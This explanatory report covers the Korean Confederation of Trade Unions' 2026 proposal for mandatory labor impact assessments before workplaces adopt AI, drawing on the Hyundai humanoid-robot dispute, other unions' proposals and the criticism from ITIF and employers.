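# The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions' Proposal for Mandatory AI Labor Impact Assessments

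## What the KCTU proposed on April 10, 2026

On April 10, 2026, the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (KCTU), one of South Korea's two national union federations, proposed that the government require labor impact assessments before workplaces adopt artificial intelligence (AI). Its leaders made the proposal to President Lee Jae Myung at a meeting in Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office in Seoul. Lee told them that there was no need for excessive fear of AI job losses, and that the policy response should be measured and draw on labor's input.

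A labor impact assessment is a study of a technology's likely effects on jobs, tasks, pay, hours, safety and monitoring, done before a workplace adopts the technology. For example, before putting robots on an assembly line, a manufacturer would work out how many jobs the robots would replace and what would change for the remaining workers. The KCTU wants the government to make these assessments mandatory.

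Unions, employers and the government disagree about whether Koreans are already losing jobs to AI, whether Korean law already gives workers a say over new technology, and whether mandatory assessments would help.

Korea already has a procedure with a confusingly similar name. The employment impact assessment (*goyong yeonghyang pyeongga*; the labor version is *nodong yeonghyang pyeongga*) estimates how government policies and projects affect jobs. It covers broad topics, which in the 2021 results presented by 고용노동부와 한국노동연구원 (2021), the Ministry of Employment and Labor (the labor ministry) and the Korea Labor Institute, included the growth of the AI economy, the food industry, pet-related businesses and green industry. Such an assessment might estimate how a national push for AI would affect total employment, but it would not show how a new chatbot would affect shifts at a particular call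 center. About eight in ten assessments take place only once the project is under way or has ended, according to 이 (2026), in *[단독] 고용영향평가 사전평가 10% 그쳐…메가프로젝트 인력예측 놓친다*.

### The meeting at Cheong Wa Dae

Lee's opening remarks, which Financial News' *President Lee* (2026) reported at length that afternoon, were mainly about fixed-term contracts. Under Korean law, an employer who keeps a fixed-term worker for more than two years must make the worker permanent. Lee argued that employers avoid this by ending contracts after one year and eleven months, waiting briefly and signing another of the same length, even for jobs where they could use someone for five or ten years. Lee said the law, which was meant to protect workers, had become one that "absolutely bans employment beyond two years".

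Lee then discussed the pay gap between regular and non-regular workers who do the same job, and companies' use of in-house subcontractors and agency staff to avoid hiring regular employees. Lee suggested that efforts to strengthen workers' position seemed to be weakening it. Lee's solution was social dialogue, the usual Korean term for talks among unions, employers and the government, in which each side would gain something in return for its concessions. Lee asked the KCTU to take a more active part in it. Lee also said that small business owners, such as suppliers and franchisees, should be able to organize and bargain collectively, which competition law now forbids.

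The Financial News account does not mention AI. The source for Lee's answer is GDELT Cloud's *South Korea’s Lee says no “excessive fear” over AI job losses* (2026), an entry in an automated database of news events that summarizes a single article. This is weak evidence, and the phrase "excessive fear" may partly reflect translation. According to the entry, Lee said that fear of AI job losses should not be excessive and that policy should be measured and draw on labor's input. The entry does not mention a labor impact assessment or record whether Lee accepted or rejected the request for one. He may have been replying to that request or speaking about AI and jobs in general.

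Neither account lists the KCTU's delegation. Yang Kyung-soo chaired the federation at the time.

Lee's opening complaint has some bearing on the AI request. It concerned the kind of rule that places a duty on employers at a known threshold and so gives them a reason to stop just short of it. A compulsory assessment would also have a threshold, the adoption of AI. An employer who wanted to avoid the duty might describe a system as ordinary software or have a subcontractor buy it. Financial News does not report Lee making this comparison. Still, a president who had just spent the opening remarks on a protective law that backfired may have been harder to persuade to support a new one.

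### What the KCTU asked for, and what it left open

No text of the proposal has turned up in a KCTU statement or a briefing from the president's office. All that is known is the demand that the government require assessments before AI is adopted. No answer from the KCTU has come to light on which employers the requirement would cover, which AI systems would trigger an assessment, who would carry it out, or what would follow from a bad result.

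Yang came closest to formulating the proposal at a different event, a press conference about AI and jobs held during the dispute over Hyundai Motor's plan to bring humanoid robots into its factories. Yang warned there that AI introduced without a labor-management agreement would quickly destroy jobs. HCAMag's *South Korea pushes AI job protection bill* quotes Yang as saying that robots and automation should go ahead only after "sufficient deliberation and agreement on how it will affect labour".

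Yang's condition requires both deliberation on a robot's effects and the union's agreement. A labor impact assessment would roughly supply the deliberation, but an employer could complete one, show it to the union and still install the robot over the union's objections. If the union's agreement were required, it could keep the robot out of the plant by withholding it. It is uncertain whether the KCTU meant the April proposal as a first step towards this stronger condition or as a substitute for it, and it would be a mistake to use the press conference to interpret the meeting with Lee. Much of what employers might fear from a union veto would not apply to a duty to study and disclose.

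Who benefits would depend on which employers the rule covers. Union members in Korea work mostly in large companies and the public sector, and small firms seldom have a union. If the rule relied on a union to demand the assessment, or to read and contest it, it would do least for the workers who now have the least protection. Covering every employer would reach them, but would also require a workshop with a handful of staff to produce a study. The KCTU has shown concern for these workers, as when Yang asked Lee in September 2025 to extend legal protection to people in businesses with fewer than five employees and to guarantee platform workers the right to unionize. But that demand was about labor law in general, and it does not settle how far an AI rule would extend.

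If a carmaker installs robots that replace a subcontractor's workers in the same plant, an assessment limited to the carmaker's own payroll would show little harm. The KCTU has long wanted lead companies to bargain with their subcontractors' workers, so it would presumably find such an assessment too narrow, though no wording from April confirms this.

Yang's press conference remark covers industrial robots and automation, but leaves unclear whether the proposal also covers software that office staff use to draft letters or answer customers, or tools that managers use to allocate shifts or rate performance. A broad definition of the systems covered would include very minor purchases. A narrow one, limited to systems that threaten jobs, would be circular, because someone would have to judge a system's effect on jobs before knowing whether a study of that effect was required.

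On the available record, the KCTU has not specified who should conduct the assessment or what the result would oblige the employer to do. Legislators could assign the assessment to the employer, a public body, or a joint committee of labor and management. The employer knows its own plans best but has the clearest interest in a reassuring result. A public body would have less stake in the result but would also know less about the workplace. Legislators could require the employer only to file a report, or they could also require it to negotiate, retrain staff or postpone the purchase.

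### Two federations and the three-way talks

The KCTU has more than one million members, according to Jung's *Labor, gov't launch consultative body as concerns rise over AI*. The other national federation is the Federation of Korean Trade Unions (FKTU). The two are rivals but often want similar things, and on February 10, 2026, their leaders met and promised to cooperate in responding to AI. The main difference between them here is how they deal with the state.

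The formal venue for social dialogue is the Economic, Social and Labor Council, a presidential body in which unions, employers and the government negotiate labor policy. The FKTU takes part, but the KCTU has refused social dialogue since 1999, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung Presides Over Senior Secretary Meeting on the 13th*. The KCTU's wariness stems from official talks it joined during the Asian financial crisis, which led to a three-way pact in 1998 that made layoffs easier. The KCTU's own delegates voted the pact down.

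Lee has tried to bring it back. The Asia Business Daily's *Participation in Social Dialogue"...Major Labor Unions Hold First Luncheon with President Lee* reported that both federations' leaders said they would take part in social dialogue at a lunch with him on September 4, 2025, the first since he took office. They seem to have meant different things by it. The FKTU's chairman, Kim Dong-myung, asked the president to gather all the economic players and work towards a grand compromise, while Yang proposed negotiations between labor and the government, which would exclude employers. In November Lee again urged labor and management not to refuse dialogue.

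The same pattern held in the spring of 2026. The Korea Times' *Tripartite council puts AI at top of agenda as robot fears grow* reported that the Council set up a committee on AI in March. The Council's chairman, Kim Jihyung, promised in The Asia Business Daily's *[Q&A] Kim Jihyung* to create the conditions for the KCTU to join. The Asia Business Daily (2026) published a photograph of a March 26 meeting between representatives of the three sides. It shows Kim with the labor minister, another member of the Council, the chairman of the FKTU and the chairman of the Korea Enterprises Federation (KEF), the employers' body in labor matters, and its caption names nobody from the KCTU.

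Lee also met the federations separately. The FKTU's leadership met Lee at the Blue House on March 24 for a series of presentations and discussions on labor policy, sector by sector, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung Holds Blue House Meeting* (2026). Lee spoke warmly, saying that workers are fundamentally in a weaker position and that overcoming polarization requires restoring a balance of power for unions (The Asia Business Daily, *President Lee*, 2026). Lee's meeting with the KCTU came seventeen days later. The KCTU kept its distance from the Council but had other access to the government, so its April 10 request was not a sudden approach.

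### The consultative body of February 11

On February 11, 2026, the KCTU and the labor ministry launched a joint consultative body, which Vice Labor Minister Kwon Chang-jun called the first structure for regular policy discussions between the two. The ministry had set up a similar body with the FKTU two days earlier and planned another with employers for February 24.

Accounts of the consultative body's purpose differ. According to Jung, the two sides meet every month to discuss labor issues and seek agreement on them. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry Launches Labor-Government Consultative Body with KCTU*, which draws on the ministry's announcement, describes the body as a channel for sharing issues and exchanging opinions, and expressly not as a bargaining body that reaches final conclusions on policy. By this account, working-level officials, including the ministry's director general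 for labor policy and the KCTU's director of planning, meet monthly. The vice minister and a KCTU vice president meet quarterly, and subcommittees deal with particular sectors. The second account is more detailed and probably closer to how the body operates. If so, the KCTU can keep raising labor impact assessments there, but the ministry has no obligation to agree to anything.

AI was a new and prominent topic at the launch. The Asia Business Daily's report of the September lunch does not mention AI; the federations' requests then concerned the retirement age, shorter working hours and the gap between secure and insecure jobs. By February the KCTU's vice president, Lee Yang-soo, was telling the ministry that AI and industrial restructuring were changing employment and how employers organize work. Lee said the government should take on institutional responsibilities "that go beyond the level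 ...". The federation called for a "human-centered" transition and said in a statement that people had to come before profit.

This helps explain why the KCTU took its request to the president instead of leaving each union to raise the matter with its own employer, though none of it amounts to a demand for an assessment. Management can refuse a union's request for a study. Only the state can require studies at every company, including those where nobody is in a position to ask for one.

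However, a drawback of this route is that employers, who would be subject to a compulsory assessment, had no seat in either the February body or a meeting that Lee hosted for the KCTU. They communicate with the ministry separately. The KCTU has stayed out of the Council, the only standing forum where it could have put the idea directly to the KEF with the government present.

### After the meeting

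Two months later, at a June 10 press conference marking the government's first year, Yang gave the government 70 points out of 100 and said it had a strategy for AI growth but no solution to polarization (Kim, 2026, *KCTU President “The Lee Jae Myung administration has only an AI growth*).

Lee still invited Yang and Kim Dong-myung to an informal tea on September 3, where he pressed for a decision within the year on raising the retirement age, according to Financial News' *President Lee Jae Myung Meets Leaders of Two Major Labor Federations* (2026). Later that month the KCTU moved closer to three-way talks. Both federations accepted an invitation from Labor Minister Kim Young-hoon to a social dialogue on a single issue, a bill to create "mega special zones", and a working group started on September 22, according to 최's *정부 '노동개악'에 민주노총 '반발'…무한루프 빠진 사회적 대화, 이번엔 다를까* (2026).

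## The unions' case for assessment before adoption

Korean unions want to discuss a machine's effect on jobs before the employer installs it. Management chooses the machine and knows, or can work out, how many workers will be needed afterwards. Workers may learn of the change only when the equipment arrives, after the employer has spent the money and reorganized the work. So the unions argue that workers need the information, and a chance to negotiate over it, while the plan can still change. Employers seldom offer either voluntarily, so the unions want the law to require both.

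The argument for assessment before adoption depends on the pressure a strike puts on a company by stopping production. If robots do much of the work, production may continue during a strike, so a union that waits until the robots are running has less bargaining power.

The argument for a legal duty depends on what employers may refuse to discuss. Under guidance that the labor ministry issued in September 2026, the decision to adopt AI is not in itself a subject on which employers must bargain. The lawyer 김 (2026) explains in *AI 도입, 노조와 어디까지 교섭해야 하나* that a union can demand talks on transfers or shift changes once the employer's plans make them objectively foreseeable. But the employer first has to draw up and disclose those plans, and a compulsory assessment would make it do so earlier.

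### Hyundai Motor and the Atlas robot

The issue became concrete in January 2026, when Hyundai Motor Group presented its plan for humanoid robots at CES, the technology fair in Las Vegas. It showed the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot from its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics. The group intended to mass-produce up to 30,000 humanoid robots by 2028 and gradually introduce them at its plants, including one in the US state of Georgia, according to The Korea Times' *Lee calls on workers to swiftly adapt to 'unavoidable' AI robotics era*. Atlas would start there with sequencing, which means picking parts and arranging them in the order the assembly line needs. Hyundai argued that Atlas would take on riskier work and reduce physical strain on workers, according to Leggett's (2026) summary in *Korean labour union sounds jobs warning over humanoid robots*.

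Hyundai's Korean union is a branch of the Korean Metal Workers' Union, which belongs to the KCTU. On January 22 it warned members in an internal letter that humanoid robots would bring "employment shocks", according to a Reuters report in ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026). The letter contrasted the workers' position with that of shareholders, whose Hyundai stock had reached record highs on news of the robot plan. In a statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026), the union described the robots as "aimed at cutting labor costs" and said not one could enter a worksite without a labor-management agreement.

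The Asia Business Daily reported that the union also said Atlas was unwelcome to workers no matter the circumstances. That is hard to reconcile with the demand for an agreement. An assessment is useful to a union only if it might accept the robots and needs to know what it would be agreeing to. Over the following months, the Hyundai union bargained for terms.

On January 29, a week after the letter, the union raised a second project, an unmanned factory initiative called "DF247". It said the group's Global Leaders Forum had discussed the initiative as a key priority earlier that month. The fully automated plants would run around the clock, and the union said there was "no place for humans anywhere in the plan". It said the effects would reach every worker in Korea, because people without wages could not buy what the factories made. The same day, President Lee told aides that nobody could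 stop the massive wagon once it started rolling.

DF247 supports the unions' argument well, because executives were apparently discussing a factory without workers before consulting the workforce. But the description comes from the union, and as reported it includes no plant, date or number of jobs. Atlas is a weaker example because Hyundai announced it publicly in Las Vegas two years before the first robot was due to start work. The union therefore knew early that robots were coming, but had no account of which Korean jobs they would affect, or when.

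In the 2026 wage talks, which opened on May 6, the union demanded "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" and a bonus worth 30 percent of the previous year's net profit. On June 24 more than 86 percent of its roughly 40,000 members voted for a strike, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee Min-hyung, 2026). Members wanted explicit assurances that new technology would not eliminate jobs or worsen conditions. Such assurances were harder for management to give than a pay rise, because the company would have to promise employment levels for future years without yet knowing what its robots could do.

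이데일리 reported in *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026) that by July 6 the two sides were close to a special pact on the industry's transition, covering AI adoption, electric vehicle plants, batteries and hydrogen fuel cells. A day later, the remaining disputes were over the retirement age and new hiring, according to 양's *현대차 노사, 임단협 장기화 조짐…14차 교섭 '분수령'* (2026). The union began striking the following week and by August 21 had walked out 15 times for a total of 60 hours, including its first full-day strike in ten years.

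The Hyundai Motor strike was probably about more than robots. 최 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*, lists the contested issues as pay and performance bonuses, the reinstatement of dismissed workers, the retirement age and regular bonuses. Robots had helped to build support for a strike in June, but by the time members walked out, the two sides had apparently settled much of what they would say about AI. Some coverage still presented it as a strike against robots, including an article reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026), which calls it the first time in the world that car workers had halted a plant over humanoid robots.

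Hyundai Motor and its union reached a tentative deal on August 25. Both sides accepted that adopting physical AI (AI that controls machines such as robots) is essential to the company's competitiveness and survival. They also agreed to "transparently share information on new projects and their implementation processes" and to respond jointly to changes in the industry, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Industry sources put the losses from the strikes at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales. Union members approved the deal with 61.55 percent of the votes cast.

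The reported terms do not include the veto that the union claimed in January, or any duty to assess a robot's effects before buying it. The company can start sharing information about a project's progress after it has decided on the project. Kia, Hyundai's sister company, reached a similar agreement with its union the same day without a strike. Kia and its union promised to face industrial change together and to try to turn greater competitiveness into job security, according to 홍 (2026), in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*.

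Hyundai also promised to hire 500 production workers, 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. 권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, interpret the deal as a trade in which the company got automation and the union got employment. The union seems to have got less than that. More than 2,000 production workers reach retirement age each year, so 500 recruits over two years would replace at most one in eight of them. Unless Hyundai hires others or the retirement age rises, its workforce will shrink without any dismissals. Present members would keep their jobs, and the people who lose out would be those Hyundai might otherwise have hired.

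An employer could argue that a new law is unnecessary because Hyundai's workers obtained a promise of information through ordinary bargaining. A union could answer that few Korean workers belong to a union able to halt production of 55,000 cars, and that even Hyundai's union did not obtain an assessment.

### What the metal workers' union wants

Park Sang-man, a former Hyundai shop-floor worker, became head of the Korean Metal Workers' Union in January 2026. In an interview on April 16, six days after the KCTU put its proposal to Lee, he said, "No AI deployment should happen without workers at the table." The interview appeared in The Korea Times article *Korea's largest industrial union criticizes employers for shutting workers out*.

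Park's examples came from work less visible than a car assembly line. In some logistics centers, he said, robots already follow digital maps of the factory floor, fetch components and deliver them to workstations or loading bays. Other machines handle parcels that people used to move by hand. Where a person once pushed a cart, Park said, there is now "a robot quietly rolling across the floor". At one such center, attached to one of the country's largest car plants, nobody had negotiated the change.

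Park also said that Hyundai's Atlas demonstration was aimed at its subcontractors. The robot took parts from a rack, packed them into a kit and sent the kit to the line, a job many subcontracted workers do at Hyundai today. If he is right, the first Atlas robots in Korea threaten subcontracted workers more than the Hyundai employees whose union negotiated the August deal.

These examples support the claim that employers introduce robots without negotiation. They are weaker evidence of the consequences, because Park did not name the sites or say how many workers lost their jobs or moved to other tasks.

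Park denied opposing technology. He said earlier automation had come in through plant-level negotiations and joint safety measures, a tradition companies were now trying to bypass. He wanted robots to go first to the most dangerous tasks, such as firefighting and underwater work in shipyards, and not to tasks that employ many people. But he also said that if companies forced the change through alone, one might have to ask whether there was a need for a movement like that of the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century.

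His union is drafting model clauses for collective agreements. They would require a company to notify the union in advance, assess with it the effects on jobs and working conditions, and disclose the data and algorithms behind any personnel decisions made with AI. The company would also have to guarantee that AI will not fully replace human judgment or secretly monitor workers without their consent. Park also wants the law to recognize a union's right to veto, or consent to, major AI deployments.

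The joint assessment is the most concrete version of the idea from within the KCTU, though it comes from the metal workers' draft, not the April proposal. The federation left open who would conduct the assessment, and the draft has management and the union do it together. But a clause in a collective agreement binds only the employer who signs it, so the carmaker's signature alone might do little for the subcontracted workers in Park's example.

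### Which harms an assessment could foresee

The unions complain of job losses, heavier or worse work, surveillance, and automated evaluation. Some of these would be easier to predict in an assessment than others.

Direct job losses are fairly easy to estimate when the machine does a defined task. If a company plans to use robots for sequencing on one line, it can count the people who do that work now, including those on a subcontractor's payroll. The estimate becomes less reliable the further ahead the plan looks. Yang Kyung-soo made this point in a television debate in February. Discussing reports that Hyundai would put robots into assembly work in 2030, he said the timing for delicate assembly work would probably depend on how quickly the robots learned. No study of a single factory could test the Hyundai union's warning that automation would drain spending from the whole economy.

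Heavier workloads are harder to foresee from an office, but workers can often say what will cause them. Lee Seung-ho, safety director of the railway workers' union, gave an example in an interview with 안 (2026), *"일자리 로봇 도입, 민주적으로 합시다"*. The railway introduced equipment that automated the replacement of sleepers, the beams beneath the rails. Its planners calculated that this removed an eighth of a crew's work, and they cut the crew from eight people to seven. But the crew still had to attend safety briefings, collect materials and travel to the site, so the equipment saved less than a sixteenth of the crew's time. On those figures, each of the seven remaining workers has at least 7 percent more work than before.

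The railway had, in effect, made an assessment and got it wrong because it lacked information the crew had about how they spend their day. The unions' premise that management alone knows what a machine will do to jobs is therefore only partly right. Management knows the plan and the budget but often not the work, which supports a joint study more than one the employer writes alone.

Other effects appear only once a system is in use. Han Seon-beom, policy director of the parcel workers' union, told 안 that drivers welcomed the wheel sorter, a conveyor that divides parcels among groups of four or five drivers. Where companies introduced it before 2020, it shortened the working day. But it also made many mistakes, and workers had to run the belt backwards to re-sort the misplaced parcels. A study done before the purchase might have predicted the shorter day but missed the extra sorting. Catching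 both would take a second study after some months of use.

Surveillance is in one respect the easiest harm to foresee, because a buyer can find out what data a system collects before switching it on. The long dispute over cameras in train cabs is an example. Main-line drivers work for two or three hours without access to a toilet, so they carry a container into the cab to use instead, and an inward-facing camera would film them using it. The railway union opposed the cameras from the time the idea surfaced around 2013, and recently agreed to filming that shows as little of the driver's body as possible. Asking drivers about their working day as part of an assessment would have revealed the problem at once.

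It is harder to predict how managers will later use the data. Startups have proposed apps that track parcel drivers' heart rates and tell them when to rest. Han fears that a company could use the same readings to end the contract of a driver with high blood pressure. An assessment can identify this risk, but preventing it requires a rule on how the company may use the data. The KCTU was already seeking such rules before April. ITIF, an American technology think tank that criticizes the federation's approach, reported in March 2026 that labor leaders wanted clearer rules for AI systems that affect hiring, evaluation or working conditions.

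### Yang's verdict and the criticism from the left

Yang's score of 70 in June was for the government's labor policy as a whole, down from the 80 he gave after its first hundred days. He argued that ordinary workers, whose real wages had been flat for five years, had not benefited from the AI-linked boom in the stock market and semiconductor profits. He also complained that few lead companies had begun bargaining with subcontracted workers under the Yellow Envelope Act, the revised union law in force since March. He said these workers had demanded talks at around 500 workplaces, but bargaining had begun at fewer than ten.

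Kim quotes Yang as saying that because AI is "an irresistible trend", "consultation with workers must be a prerequisite". Yang wanted discussion forums in the workplace, in each industry and in society as a whole. His position keeps the principle behind the April proposal but is weaker than his earlier condition for robots, which required the union's agreement.

In *민주노총, '사회적 대화 참여'가 아니라 '전략 없음'이 문제다!*, Hong Myung-kyo (2026), an activist with the group Platform C, objects to the premise that AI adoption is unstoppable. Hong argues that employers are pursuing it for profit and control over labor, and that a union that begins by calling it unstoppable has already given up the right to refuse it and can only bargain over compensation.

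Hong's main evidence is the February debate. A robotics professor had suggested that experienced workers could find new work teaching robots. Yang agreed, and said that carworkers' skills were a valuable asset that robots needed to learn from. He said society should therefore recognize the workers' right to a share of the resulting wealth, and the government could use the money to create good jobs. To Hong, this amounts to workers selling the raw material for their own replacements. Hong argues that Yang should have demanded limits on the collection of data about people's work, a right to refuse it, and workers' consent before an employer introduces an algorithm.

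Hong also thinks the fear of mass job loss is exaggerated and useful to employers, because frightened workers accept lower pay and worse conditions. Cleaning, cooking, maintenance and care are difficult or expensive to automate. Hong thinks "digital Taylorism" is more likely, with cameras, sensors and wearable devices recording workers' every gesture and pause by the second. The term refers to Frederick Taylor, an engineer who timed workers' movements to make them work faster. If Hong is right, an assessment that mainly counted jobs would miss the more serious harm.

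Hong is particularly harsh about how the KCTU's leaders deal with President Lee, writing that they are eager to meet him but do not say what they should when they do. The April proposal is evidence against this, because in it they asked for something specific that employers would dislike. But its gaps give some support to Hong's broader charge that the federation has no strategy on AI.

The charge applies more to the KCTU's chair than to the federation as a whole. Hong's call for consent is close to Park's demand for a veto, and the metal workers' draft clauses cover secret monitoring as well as jobs. The KCTU was also divided over whether to join social dialogue. Its central executive committee rejected the idea, and when Yang put it to a delegates' meeting anyway, some delegates walked out and the vote was postponed. Yang then said he would put it to the full membership during the federation's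 election in November. Hong thinks this is the wrong debate, because talks achieve little for a federation that has not organized its members around clear demands.

### Bargaining over how workers use AI

Oh Min-gyu, research director at the labor institute Haebang ("liberation"), made more specific demands in two columns in November 2026. The earlier one, *美교사연맹과 앤트로픽의 'AI 교섭'이 한국 노동운동에 던지는 질문* (2026), presents an American agreement as an example to follow. On November 10, the American Federation of Teachers and New York City's teachers' union signed a 30-page agreement with the AI company Anthropic, which had released a version of Claude for teachers that summer. The agreement bars the company from training its models on student and teacher data. It also prohibits automated grading and discipline, and requires a privacy impact assessment before the company adds risky new functions.

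Oh points out that the unions negotiated with the supplier, which does not employ teachers and had no duty to bargain with them. They argued over the conditions for using AI in schools rather than whether to use it, and they drafted the rules themselves. Oh says these rules reflect detailed knowledge of classrooms, unlike most AI clauses in collective agreements, which are abstract declarations. The requirement to assess new functions also addresses a weakness of studies made only before adoption, since a supplier can change its software after the customer has bought it.

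The agreement is an imperfect precedent for Korean factories. It mostly concerns privacy and data use, and Oh reports no provision on the number of teaching jobs. It also covers a product for teachers and does not automatically extend to education apps that other companies build on Claude.

Oh's second column, *우리 목소리 들어달라"는 AI 도입 기업들, 노동자 목소리부터 들어라* (2026), is about employers that use AI. General Motors, JPMorgan and other large American companies had just formed an association to tell policymakers that companies using AI deserved a hearing. Oh replies that employees are the ones who make AI work. Call center staff correct or discard the answers that AI suggests and calm the customers it has angered. Delivery riders find the right entrance when the map is wrong. Estimates of the time a system will save seldom include this work.

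Office staff at GM's Korean subsidiary complain that managers are checking how much each person uses an AI tool from the company Glean. The evidence for these checks is a union newsletter. Oh infers that the figures will be used in performance reviews, and says the company did not bargain or consult over the practice. GM has also begun to score its suppliers' automation worldwide, including that of parts makers in Korea, on a five-point scale from manual work to a "smart factory" that adapts using AI and data. Oh argues that if GM can press its suppliers to automate, the suppliers' workers should be able to question GM and bargain with it about the effects on their jobs, workload and safety.

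Oh wants employers to include AI's effects on safety in their workplace risk assessments. The assessments would cover the pace of work, the pressure of being monitored, the work of correcting errors, and mental strain. Labor and management would review them together at regular intervals. Employers would also have to disclose what they collect about workers' use of AI, and could not use it to appraise workers, discipline them or push them to work faster.

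## The case against: slower adoption and protection of insiders

The most detailed published criticism of Korean unions' calls for labor impact assessments is *KCTU's Digital Policy Push Risks Protecting Yesterday's Jobs*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. It came out in March 2026, about three weeks before the KCTU met President Lee, so it responds to earlier union calls and not to the April proposal. It mentions assessments only briefly. ITIF mainly argues that the KCTU puts too much effort into restricting AI and too little into helping workers adapt to it.

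ITIF, a nonprofit founded in 2006, describes itself as independent and nonpartisan. Companies, charitable foundations and individuals fund it. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Samsung, the online retailer Coupang, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and Boston Dynamics among those that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Boston Dynamics makes the Atlas robot, and ITIF's *Hyundai Motor’s Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea’s Real AI Challenge* (2026) defended Hyundai's plans for it. These interests are a good reason to check ITIF's figures, but they do not make its arguments wrong.

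### When a study becomes a permit

ITIF accepts that Korea needs safeguards on AI that evaluates, monitors or manages workers, and that labor should help shape digital policy. It objects to a "de facto permission structure", in which companies hold back a technology until there is broad agreement on it.

The article does not explain how an assessment would lead to that, but it could happen fairly easily. If the law forbids an employer to use a system until an assessment is complete, anyone who can delay the assessment can delay the system. Union members of a joint committee could refuse to sign the assessment, or the union could complain to the labor ministry that the assessment left out a group of workers. Unions would then have something close to a veto, even though the National Assembly had not voted to give them one.

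Bargaining rules add to the problem by giving employers a reason to write vague assessments. *Korea limits scope for strikes over bonuses, AI and factory moves* (Lim, 2026) reports that under the labor ministry's guidance of September 3, unions can demand talks about AI's effects only once those effects are foreseeable. An assessment predicting that 40 people would change shifts would be strong evidence that the change was foreseeable. An employer that wrote an honest assessment could therefore expose itself to bargaining and, if the talks failed, to a strike.

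No known KEF comment addresses the April proposal. The closest is an employers' statement that 이데일리 attributes to the KEF, issued on the day of the guidance. It said that reassigning staff because of a new factory or a new technology such as AI should in principle not be grounds for a labor dispute, according to 류 (2026), in *경영계 "AI 도입 따른 배치전환, 노동쟁의서 제외해야"*. The employers argued that such reassignments staff a new or larger operation and are not meant to cut existing jobs. They said companies cannot find enough skilled workers and researchers through hiring alone, so a new plant might be unable to run if staffing talks dragged on. They wanted the National Assembly to write the exclusion into the Trade Union Act.

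An employers' body with that aim would presumably oppose a study that gave unions grounds to demand talks. But the statement was about strikes, and its reasoning fits new factories better than AI. A company that opens a plant needs more people, while one that puts robots on an existing line may need fewer, and an assessment would be one way to find out whether it does.

Asia Business Daily's *Differences in Determining Employer Status of Primary Contractors* went further, warning that a wave of union demands under the Yellow Envelope Act to bargain over managerial decisions could halt the adoption of physical AI. That did not happen at Hyundai Motor, where the union accepted physical AI in the August deal.

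Unions can reply that the law could require a study without making employers wait for approval. It could set a deadline, let the employer go ahead once it has filed the study, and punish a bad study with a fine. The European Union's Platform Work Directive imposes a roughly similar duty. According to the OECD's *Seizing the opportunities and managing the risks*, digital labor platforms must evaluate at least every two years how automated monitoring and decision systems affect working conditions, and share the results with workers' representatives and the authorities. However, these evaluations cover systems already in use, so the directive does not show that a study before adoption would cause no delay.

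ITIF still has reason for suspicion, because some unions do want a permission system, as Park Sang-man's demand for a legal veto shows. Australia's union federation has sought "AI Implementation Agreements" that would cover job security and retraining and require employers to consult staff before introducing AI. HRD's *Ai Group critical of union push for AI agreements* reports that an Australian employers' association objected, saying companies must stay free to decide how and when they adopt AI. The argument against requiring permission is strong against a veto but weak against a duty to file a study, and the KCTU has not said which it wants.

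ITIF prefers the labor ministry's 2026 work plan, which includes surveys of AI's effects by industry and occupation and an ethics guideline for AI at work. Surveys do not delay adoption, but their value depends on who is surveyed. A separate government survey on AI's social impact, by the National Information Society Agency, covers executives and personnel managers at 500 companies but no workers. After lawmakers criticized the survey's design in October, *AI가 일자리에 미칠 영향 조사한다면서⋯노동자는 뺐다* (최효경, 2026) reported that only one of the seven experts who reviewed the questions specialized in employment. The agency and the science ministry promised to bring labor into the discussion.

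### Slow adoption and weak retraining

ITIF argues that slow adoption of AI by companies and a lack of worker training are bigger problems for Korea than harmful uses of AI. It points out that 13 percent of Korean adults take part in adult learning, compared with an OECD average of 40 percent, and that only 42 percent of firms that have adopted AI train employees to work with it.

These figures match their sources. The first two come from an OECD survey conducted in 2022 and 2023, before most of today's workplace AI existed. The OECD's *Where, what and how are adults learning?* counts people aged 25 to 65 who took a job-related course or studied for a qualification in the previous 12 months. It excludes learning from colleagues or by doing the job, but Korea does poorly there too, since more than one in five Korean employees say they never learn anything new at work. Korea's rate for courses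 and qualifications was the lowest among the countries surveyed, which did not include every OECD member. It was also 26 points lower than a decade earlier, but that comparison is unreliable because the questions were reworded. The 42 percent comes from the OECD's *The impact of AI on the labour market*, which adds that large firms train their staff more often than small ones.

The claim that adoption is slow is harder to assess. In *사업체의 AI 도입 현황 및 영향에 대한 탐색적 분석*, a study for the Korea Labor Institute, 김기민 (2026) reports that only 5.0 percent of workplaces used AI at the end of 2023, up from 1.5 percent a year earlier. In an OECD survey a year later, 31 percent of small and medium-sized Korean firms said they had adopted AI, compared with 27 percent in Japan and 51 percent in Germany. Workers seem to be ahead of their employers. Jang, also of the Korea Labor Institute, reports that 51.8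 percent of Korean workers have used generative AI for work, about twice the American share.

These studies measure different things at different times, but they do not suggest that Korea as a whole is slow. The gap in adoption is between large and small companies. Kim Gi-min's study found that 16.9 percent of workplaces with 500 or more staff used AI, compared with 2.4 percent of small and medium-sized firms. Smaller Korean firms told the OECD that the most important barrier to using generative AI was a lack of skills in the company. They also cited cost and a poor fit with their business or culture. Small firms have almost no union members, so union resistance can hardly explain why they use AI less.

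That answer supports ITIF's position on training, but it does not show that a new duty would be harmless. A firm that lacks the skills to use AI probably also lacks the skills to assess it. In June 2026 ITIF opposed a tax on AI, arguing that government should help firms adopt the technology "without making the use of AI itself more expensive", according to the summary in ITIF's *Publications*. A compulsory assessment would also raise the cost of using AI, at least slightly.

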